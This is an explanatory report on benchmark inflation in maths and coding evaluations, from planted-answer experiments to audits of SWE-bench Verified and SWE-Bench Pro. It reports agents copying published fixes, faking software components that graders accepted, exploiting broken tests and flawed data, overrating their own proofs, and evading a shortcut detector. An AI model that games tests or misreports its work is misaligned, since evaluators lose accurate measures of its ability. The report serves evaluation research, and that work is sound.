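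The experiment does not measure how often agents find answers in ordinary tests, because the researchers planted the answers. It gives no value for q, and Luo and Peng say they are not estimating how common the problem is. It also cannot prove that any single pass depended on the planted answer, since a model can fail a question once and pass it the next time for other reasons. The questions also had unusually short answers, averaging about 2.5 words, compared with 8.2 for the questions the researchers had to leave out.

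A follow-up run with Llama shows why disqualifying every suspicious pass is too harsh. Llama passed 55 of the 135 questions unaided and 85 with the right answer planted, including 50 that it had also passed unaided. An auditor who disqualified every pass in which Llama had read the planted answer could therefore discard up to 50 passes that did not depend on it.

Luo and Peng also tried a simple detector that looks for a single source covering both the question and the model's answer. When it compared a Llama run that had depended on the planted answer with an honest success, it ranked the first as more suspicious 93% of the time. When the researchers split the answer across two sources, this fell to 38%, worse than guessing, although Llama still scored 11.8 points higher with the right answer planted than with the wrong one. An auditor's catch rate for one kind of shortcut may therefore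 be a very poor estimate of the rate for another.

### Why one inflation figure cannot be reused

Dividing other scores by an inflation ratio measured once won't reliably correct them, because the ratio depends on q and r, and both change with the tasks, tools, instructions and model.

Harder tasks can increase inflation by raising q and lowering r. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solutions and exploitable bugs in three puzzle games and made each game harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models took the shortcuts more often as the difficulty rose. An agent is also less likely to solve a harder task without the shortcut, so r should fall. If q rose from 40% to 60% and r fell from 0.58 to 0.30, P/C would rise from 1.2 to 1.72.

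The kind of shortcut also matters. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build statistical models from data with a planted flaw. Agents exploited the flaw in 82.5% of runs when the same people or devices appeared in both the training and test data, which let an agent look up a value it should have predicted. The rate was 16.3% when the data held no pattern and the only way to score well was to fit the public test labels. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaked material raised performance by at most 4% on benchmarks for agents that research questions on the web.

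The effect of instructions varies by model. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning against invalid methods lowered the rate by 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but raised it by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Models differ a great deal even on identical tasks. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. The model version explained 44% of the variation in rule-breaking, while the task and the pressure in the prompt together explained 5%. The tasks were all easy and all contained the same kind of trap, so this result is compatible with the evidence that tasks matter. Because every pass was a shortcut by design, S was zero. The study therefore measures a tendency to cheat and can't be used to calculate an inflation ratio.

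Evaluators also cannot use a model's general ability to decide how much to adjust its score. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden software tests shrank as models became more capable, whereas Jain found larger gaps in newer Claude models and AISI found no clear trend. These studies may be measuring different things, since a weak model may write code that passes only the visible tests, while finding a published fix takes some skill. Earlier versions of a model are a poor guide too. Ozer and colleagues found several model families in which a new version cheated far less than the one before it, so a ratio measured on the old version would have overcorrected the new version's score.

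## Mathematics graded by the final answer

Contest mathematics shows how quickly a measured inflation ratio can go out of date. Each problem has one right answer, the written solution lays out the reasoning, and experts can mark both. Researchers who compared the two in 2024 and 2025 found that models' answers were much better than their reasoning. By 2026 the gap had nearly closed for the strongest models.

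### How answer-only grading works

On most mathematics benchmarks, the model writes out a solution and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the key, treating equivalent forms such as 3/2 and 1.5 as the same. It ignores everything outside the box. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest that developers often use to test their models, suits this method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

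This kind of grading judges answers accurately. In *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024), GPT-4 compared answers with the key and was more than 97% accurate on 500 manually checked examples.

Lucky guesses still pass. A random guess at an AIME answer succeeds one time in a thousand, but many problems have far fewer plausible answers. Mao and colleagues calculated that a program with no mathematical ability would score 33.0% on their 270 problems if it always answered "no" to yes-or-no questions, 0 to questions that ask for a number, and so on.

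Turning proofs into short-answer questions adds to the problem. One exercise in the textbook used for CHAMP asks for a proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime when n is greater than 1. Mao and colleagues changed it to ask how many values of n from 1 to 99 give a prime. The answer is 1, and a model that tries only n = 1, 2 and 3 will get it right.

Checking only a few cases can also mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where it equals 41². GPT-4 relied on a few cases in a CHAMP problem where the task was to find the smallest difference between a power of 36 and a power of 5. It tried five pairs, got differences of 31, 1,291, 11, 89 and 1,271, and answered 11. That is correct, but five trials cannot rule out a smaller difference between larger powers.

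GPT-4 got full marks for its answer without doing any of the proof, which is short. Powers of 36 end in 6 and powers of 5 end in 5, so the difference ends in 1 when the power of 36 is larger and in 9 when the power of 5 is larger. The only possible differences below 11 are therefore 1 and 9. If 36ᵐ − 5ⁿ were 1, then 5ⁿ would equal (6ᵐ − 1)(6ᵐ + 1), but 6ᵐ + 1 ends in 7 and cannot divide a power of 5. If 5ⁿ − 36ᵐ were 9, then 5ⁿ would be divisible by 9, which is also impossible.

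Models sometimes jump to the right answer without deriving it, which Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a miracle step. Their paper, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describes a small Qwen3 model that had to find every pair of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two simple pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation and checked it only for n = 1.

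The researchers suspected that the model already had access to the answer, so they made it respond without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Picking 64 of the thousand possible AIME answers at random would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which it had taken a miracle step, and for 63% of those it had got right through other flawed reasoning.

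Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor, though they acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. One of their four benchmarks was AIME 2024. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs that models had seen the AIME 2024 problems in training.

### A wrong derivation of a right answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, reproduce a model's solution to a geometry problem. In triangle ABC, side AC is longer than AB. The line that bisects angle A meets BC at D, and E is the point on line AD closest to B. Given that AB = 5, BE = 4 and AE = 3, the task is to find the value of

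(AC + AB)/(AC − AB) × ED

The model placed A at (0, 0), E at (3, 0) and B at (3, 4), so the bisector runs along the horizontal axis. It wrote x for the length of AC and used the rule that the bisector divides BC in the ratio of the other two sides, which makes D's position a weighted average of the positions of B and C. All of this is correct.

The first mistake came when the model calculated the height of D. It used 0 for the height of B, which is 4, and concluded that C lies on the horizontal axis at (x, 0). That is impossible, because the axis cuts angle A in half and so cannot also be one of its sides. With C in the wrong place, the model obtained

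ED = 5(x − 3)/(x + 5)

and the expression it had to evaluate became 5(x − 3)/(x − 5). It then declared that this equals 3.

With the wrong height for B, the expression is 7 at x = 10 and more than 5 for every x greater than 5, so it never equals 3 in that range. But 3 is the right answer. With the correct height, C is at (3x/5, −4x/5) and ED is 3(x − 5)/(x + 5). Multiplying ED by (x + 5)/(x − 5) gives 3, whatever the value of x.

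Guo and colleagues classify this as a calculation error in the last step. But the misplaced point came earlier, and the last step looks more like a miracle step than an algebra mistake. The model may have memorized the answer, or it may have guessed that the answer had to be a constant and chosen one of the lengths in the question.

### Answers compared with whole solutions

Mao and colleagues measured how common such cases were in 2024. They gave each of four models a quarter of the CHAMP problems and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution themselves. GPT-4 Turbo gave the right answer to 56.7% of its problems but a fully correct solution to only 22.4%. For Google's PaLM 2 Medium, the figures were 19.1% and 1.5%.

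Grading only the final answers would also have missed the benefit of giving GPT-4 relevant theorems and hints. With these in the prompt, its share of fully correct solutions rose from 17.6% to 33.8%, while its share of correct final answers fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.9%.

In June 2025, Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, two now-obsolete models trained to reason at length. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly (80.1%). After three rounds of review by different people, graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in 58 of those 117, or 39.7% of all the problems, so the inflation ratio against the solve rate was about 2. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models answered 13 of 31 correctly, and none of the 13 solutions was sound.

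The 39.7% probably understates how often the models reasoned their way to the answer, because a single faulty step disqualified a solution. In one problem, an intelligence station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, what is the chance that it uses A in week 7? The model correctly reasoned that the chance in any week is a third of the chance that A was not in use the week before. It applied this rule six times and reached the right answer, 61/243. It then tried to confirm the result with a general formula but made two sign errors that cancelled out.

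The annotators failed this solution, and strictly speaking they were right, since it contains false statements. But the model had already derived the answer properly, so this was not a shortcut success.

Mang and colleagues put such harmless errors in a separate category. Of the 131 faults they counted in right answers from the small Qwen3 model, 15 had no effect on the result. The largest category contained 34 operations that the model had not shown to be valid, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Miracle steps and general rules inferred from a few cases accounted for 21 faults each.

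Repeated attempts widen the gap between right answers and sound solutions. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the small model found the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but a sound solution on only 26.7%. An AI judge, which agreed well with human experts, decided which solutions were sound. When the researchers trained the model by rewarding the quality of the whole solution instead of the answer alone, the share of problems with a sound solution rose to 62.6%. This suggests that much of the weakness came from how developers had trained the model.

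Stronger models reasoned better. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates would not apply to an ordinary test, because the questions were unusually easy to get right through flawed reasoning, but the difference between the models is still informative.

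*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their national IMO selection, marked 5,062 AI-written proofs. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when it also had to give a valid proof, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Part of Gemini's loss may be marking error, since the judges' rate of disagreement implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. The judges also tolerated minor omissions, which helps explain why both losses are smaller than the one Guo and colleagues report.

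### Olympiad proofs in 2025

Some contests, such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), ask for proofs. The USAMO has six problems, and students qualify for it partly through the AIME. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release in March, before any model could have trained on them.

Each model attempted each problem four times, with instructions to include every step. The four graders had backgrounds like those of the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*. There was no official marking scheme, so they wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem. The scheme for Problem 1, about the digits of a large number, gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it into a usable form, two for proving a lower bound and one for finishing the argument. Two graders independently marked each solution.

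Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models available when the problems came out, with 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. A version of DeepSeek R1 released in May later scored 12.6, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored less than 5%, and o3-mini averaged 0.9 points. By then, leading models were matching or beating top human contestants on the AIME.

USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the stricter marking does not explain the whole drop. *Brains vs. Bytes*, by Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), separates the two effects better because it compares answers and solutions on the same problems. Seven evaluators marked solutions to candidate problems for the IMO. On problems with a definite answer, DeepSeek R1 got 63.2% of the answers right, but none of the solutions behind those answers was fully correct. o3-mini got 48.3% of the answers right, and 14.3% of the solutions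 behind them were fully correct.

Petrov and colleagues also saw signs that training on boxed answers had affected how models wrote proofs. Problem 5 asks for all positive whole numbers k that make a certain expression a whole number. QwQ correctly deduced that every even k works, then reasoned that it should give a single number and boxed 2. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so a reader could not rely on them to report failure.

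Grading by AI would have hidden most of this. o3-mini had the marking scheme and a correct solution, but it gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders. The newer o4-mini was closer to the human marks overall, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 points where the human graders gave 1.2.

### Proof scores after March 2025

Four months after the USAMO test, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the IMO, enough for a gold medal, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its result was officially graded and certified, so lenient marking by the developer cannot explain it.

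*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and 92.3% on MathArena's retired final-answer problems. At least for this model on this kind of contest, a high final-answer score no longer hides an inability to write proofs. The two sets of problems differ, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.5 is better at proofs than at final answers.

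MathArena used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each proof in a standard format. Three models from different companies then marked it, and the team reviewed every solution by hand. The team also had to revise most of the marking schemes, some of which rejected valid variations on a known approach. Small flaws in the schemes' wording were a major cause of disagreement between the AI and human graders.

Scores from AI graders alone need more caution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a 2025 paper, tested a grader based on o3 and found that it scored 10.8% of proofs over a point too high and 12.2% over a point too low. These errors nearly cancel in an average, but they matter for any single proof. The grader sometimes rewarded a proof for following the layout of the marking scheme, or treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. In *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*,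 the software company Cline used AI graders for the 2026 IMO and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect 42, which it says other groups have reproduced. An error of a point or two could decide the result for models near the gold-medal cut-off of 29.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) provides evidence from outside the contests that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks with model size among the best and largest models. The paper attributes this to their relying less on superficial patterns. An earlier study had found that the gap grew with model size, which suggested that bigger models just knew more answers.

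Grading has become harder as the problems have moved closer to research. For the second round of First Proof, a test with problems from working mathematicians, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review the AI solutions. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal would. Scientific American reports that some solutions were so borderline that the final scores remained uncertain.

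### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a theorem and its proof. Its checker accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms or from results already proved. This tests the whole argument, whereas an answer key covers only the final answer and a tired referee may miss a faulty step.

Such a checker would have rejected the triangle solution at the claim that 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) equals 3. It would also reject canceling x from both sides of an equation without a proof that x is not zero, the kind of lapse that Mang and colleagues found most often. It would not accept five successful trials as proof of a statement about all powers of 36 and 5.

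Lean's checker cannot determine whether the formal theorem matches the problem the mathematician intended, so someone still has to compare the two. It also does not test where a proof came from, so a model that has memorised a published proof will pass. A Lean proof is therefore conclusive evidence that the formal theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the model could prove something new.

In 2025, a test that accepted only formal proofs would have greatly underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, as the best model specialised for formal proofs in Lean. Petrov and colleagues note that a minor error can make a formal checker reject an otherwise valid proof.

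Formal proof was far more common by October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians. Human readers have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so line by line.

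OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, since nobody could have refereed 400 research papers in a day. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them, which is remarkable for research problems but a much lower success rate than the number of manuscripts might suggest.

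### Why the 2025 discount did not last

The critics of 2025 were right about the models they tested. DeepSeek R1's final answers greatly overstated its ability to construct a sound argument. But applying the same discount to later models would have been a mistake. Dividing GPT-5.5's 92.3% on final answers by the ratio of 2 from *Right Is Not Enough* gives an expected proof score of about 46%. Its actual score on the 2026 USAMO was more than twice that, even though the problems are harder than those of most answer-only contests.

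In early 2025, answer scores were already close to their maximum, while proof scores were close to zero. Proof-writing could therefore improve enormously with hardly any change in answer scores, and a forecaster who watched only answer scores would have missed most of the progress. The low proof scores also reflected what developers had chosen to reward. Developers could change that quickly, so a forecaster who mistook the low scores for a limit on the models' reasoning might have expected much slower progress.

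A forecaster would have done better to follow proof scores directly. Even so, the July IMO result would have been hard to predict in March, when only one model had scored above 5% on the USAMO.

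## Software engineering benchmarks and their audits

Audits in 2025 and 2026 found large errors in the main software engineering benchmarks, even though these usually grade code by running tests, which seem harder to satisfy by accident than an answer key. Some tests rejected correct repairs, others accepted incomplete ones, and agents often copied a published repair instead of writing their own. Each audit measured only some of these errors, so none of their headline figures is the total error in a score.

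### Where SWE-bench tasks come from

The designers of SWE-bench collected its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Epoch AI explains that the designers kept merged pull requests that fixed a reported problem and changed the project's tests. The problem report became the task description, and the programmer's tests became the grader. The original collection had 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark with tasks that engineers wrote from scratch.

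This method produces many realistic tasks easily, but the description and the tests often do not match. The programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change, including its function names and error messages. The problem report may leave out details that the programmers settled in discussion. An agent that sees only the report can write an equally good fix and still fail the tests.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

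### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

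In about 49 of those tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type information. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description. An agent that fully meets the description but gives the function another name will fail, because the tests cannot start.

In about 26 more tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

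The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. This sample was also more likely to include tasks whose tests are too strict, since those tests cause failures, than tasks whose tests are too lenient. Models pass lenient tests more easily, so most tasks with such tests were probably among the 362 that OpenAI did not examine.

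If no honest agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved almost 97% of the other tasks. In that case, SWE-bench Verified would have understated the best models' abilities.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it wrote one because the hidden tests would probably check for new behaviour. A faulty test like this favours a model that can recall the project's later history over one that only understands the problem.

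OpenAI looked more widely for memorised repairs by having GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the published repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment word for word from code that the repair had deleted. General skill at Python is unlikely to explain this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced SWE-bench repairs far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

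OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, or how many it passed only because it remembered them. The audit therefore shows that memorisation occurred but gives no value for the shortcut share q. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to memorisation. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, of which 18 are private. The public codebases have licences that restrict their use in training commercial models. The average repair changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 12 lines in one file on typical older benchmarks. An engineer reviewed every task and clarified its description. Developers usually report scores on the 731 public tasks.

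The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI checked these in two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, not the 59.4% from the earlier audit.

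If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of them. Even if it passed every sound task, those would account for only 70 points:

80.3% − 70% = 10.3 percentage points

At least 75 passes were therefore on broken tasks. The minimum is 56 with the lower count of 200 broken tasks and 105 with the higher count of 249. The true number is probably larger, because the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task.

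Whether these passes are suspicious depends on what is wrong with the task. Among the four kinds of flaw OpenAI lists, overly strict tests require an implementation detail that the description omits, and underspecified descriptions leave out behaviour that the tests require. In both cases an honest, correct solution will usually fail, so it is unclear how an agent that passes knew what to write. It may have remembered the published repair, looked it up, or guessed well from the style of the surrounding code. A misleading description raises the same doubt, because an agent that follows it will fail.

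Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass and be counted as a success. Passing such tests is no reason to suspect a lookup or a memorised repair, because an honest solution passes them too.

Low-coverage tests were the main flaw in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers, too few to account for all the passes on broken tasks. Even if the model passed every one of those tasks, about 26 other passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', must have been on tasks where a normal correct solution should have failed. Those passes make up between 4 and 5 points of the 80.3%. Some may be legitimate, since reviewers make mistakes and a capable agent can sometimes guess a missing name. The calculation can't show how the agent reached them.

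### How many repairs agents copied

For Cursor's audit, Jain had an AI auditor read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the merged pull request or the fixed file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, because the test environment contained later versions of the code. The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

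Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

These results give P = 0.871, q = 0.63 and C = 0.730, which is enough to use the formulas for the solve rate and for r, the fraction of shortcut passes that the agent can replace with honest ones:

S = 0.871 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.32

r = (0.730 − 0.322)/(0.871 × 0.63) = 0.74

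The model passed about 637 tasks. It retrieved the repair in roughly 401 of them and derived it in the other 236. With retrieval blocked, it passed about 534 tasks. If these included the same 236, it also solved about 298 of the 401 tasks on which it had previously copied the repair.

The model copied most of its successful repairs, yet copying added only 14 points to its score. Retrieving a published repair takes less work than writing one, so the model often did it even when it could have written its own. The 63% shows how the model behaves with web access, while the 73.0% is a better guide to how many of these problems it could solve without the published repair.

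Cursor did not report how often its auditor was wrong, but errors would affect S much more than r. If the true shortcut share were 50%, S would be 44% and r would be 0.68. If it were 75%, S would be 22% and r would be 0.78. The conclusion that the model could replace most of its copied repairs holds across this range.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar value. It describes a frontier model that copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, which gives an r of about 0.68. The paper also cites a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Some tasks change from pass to fail by chance when a test is repeated, so both estimates of r are probably a little too low.

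Cursor's 73.0% may still include passes from memory, while over-strict tests may have caused some of the failures.

The effect varied greatly between models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in discrediting public ones, but it also published a bad result for its own model, which makes the comparison more credible.

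On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking retrieval reversed a ranking. With open access, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. With restricted access, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.6% while Opus 4.6 stayed at 76.1%. Blocking retrieval also cut the lead of Opus 4.8 Max over Opus 4.6 by more than half, from 14.8 points to 6.0.

Newer models do not always copy more. When Dan and colleagues ran the later Claude Opus 5 with open internet access, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code. The two teams used different test setups, and Jain reports that models attempted more shortcuts when instructed to work without stopping.

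Access to old repairs can distort training as well as testing. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The test environments still contained the project history, including the repairs.

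### A repaired version of the benchmark

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. AI agents searched for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults the agents reported. When the engineers revised a task's instructions, someone who had seen neither the original task nor the published repair had to solve it from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

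They sorted the 480 changed or discarded tasks by their main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Too high |
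| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Defects that could fail correct work affected 403 tasks, compared with 56 that made a task easier or let incomplete work pass. These counts do not measure how much each defect changed scores. In 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader ran fewer irrelevant tests. Many of those tasks may already have produced the right result, so the 480 tasks are not a new estimate of how many were broken.

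Some of the repairs made a large difference. In one task, the agent has to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program cannot read an application's name, it has to use the folder's name instead. The original test expected "Sample" for a folder named "Sample.app", but the instructions did not mention removing the ending, and every agent failed. After an engineer added the missing instruction, all five systems in the comparison passed.

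The team also blocked all network access during each run except the connection to the AI model, and graded the submitted code in a fresh environment. The fresh environment mattered because some agents that could not download a software component had made a fake one outside their submitted code, and the original grader would have accepted the result.

Under these stricter conditions, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks, failing four. The weakest of the eleven systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, passed 87.2%. These models are newer than those behind the 80.3% in July, and the team had removed some of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks does not explain the whole increase. But the strongest models can pass almost every task without web access, which contradicts the idea that high scores on SWE-Bench Pro depended mainly on looking up answers.

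The models may still have memorized some of the repairs, because the projects published them before developers trained the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent this.

The tests may also still be too lenient. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked an AI model to write code that would pass the tests but behave differently from the published fix. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older model succeeded on 11 and a newer one on 28 or 29, depending on the run. The measured share of vulnerable tasks therefore depends partly on the attacking model. These experiments measure how often a model can produce such code when asked to, and ordinary agents may submit it much less often.

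### Incomplete repairs that pass

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing submissions on five coding benchmarks to find out how often ordinary submissions are wrong. For each submission, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for one that the code might violate, and wrote a new test for it. The researchers kept the test only if the published repair passed it. If the submission failed the test, a second agent checked that the task description required the tested behaviour.

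On SWE-bench Verified, this process rejected 61 of 805 passes (7.6%), which lowered the score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, it rejected 219 of 751 passes (29.2%), which lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. Both sets of results come from GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, with two attempts at each task.

The figure for SWE-bench Verified fits other evidence. Sahoo and colleagues found incomplete repairs in about 3.6% of the passes they examined, and an earlier study that added tests to the benchmark found that agents had passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect code. These figures measure slightly different things, but all are well below 10%.

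The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which low-coverage tests were the main flaw in less than a tenth of the tasks. The results differ partly because OpenAI's reviewers assessed the tasks, whereas Yao and colleagues searched each submission for any violated requirement. Tests can cover a feature reasonably well and still miss the one case that a particular agent overlooked. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also larger, so each has more requirements for an agent to miss.

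Across all five benchmarks, the audit rejected 34.4% of passes. Nearly two-thirds of those passes came from DeepSWE, where the rejection rate was 43.5%, so the overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE. Rajan also audited passing DeepSWE submissions and judged 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) to be wrong. Both audits compared submissions with the published solution and relied on AI models to judge what the task required. Their rejection rates for DeepSWE differ by a factor of almost fifty, which suggests that the share of passes judged wrong depends heavily on how strictly the judge reads the task description.

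Yao and colleagues' cheaper method gives another reason for caution. It takes a test that exposed a fault in one submission and runs it on all the others for the same task. Only 49% of the resulting rejections matched the full audit's findings. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, which can lead two careful reviewers to different conclusions about whether the same code is complete. A sample of human judgements would be the best way to tell which audit is more accurate.

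### Code that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers judge more than whether code works, and in METR's merge study they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The study covered five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and 95 tasks from three projects. Of its 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

METR included the failed patches to see whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainers found that this had happened in only one of the 27 tasks involved. OpenAI found faults in most of the 138 tasks it audited. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas many of METR's patches came from weaker models that had made mistakes. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

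METR's adjustment for the maintainers' strictness towards human work reduced the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. The adjustment relies on only 47 human patches, so the approval rate it uses could be off by about 13 points either way. METR's stated margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers also worked without some of the automatic checks they normally use, although METR's instruction to ignore missing tests favoured the AI patches.

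The study offers little evidence about whether the gap was growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR (2025) had found a larger gap in a smaller study. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then graded 15 of its submissions holistically and found none that a project could merge without substantial further work.

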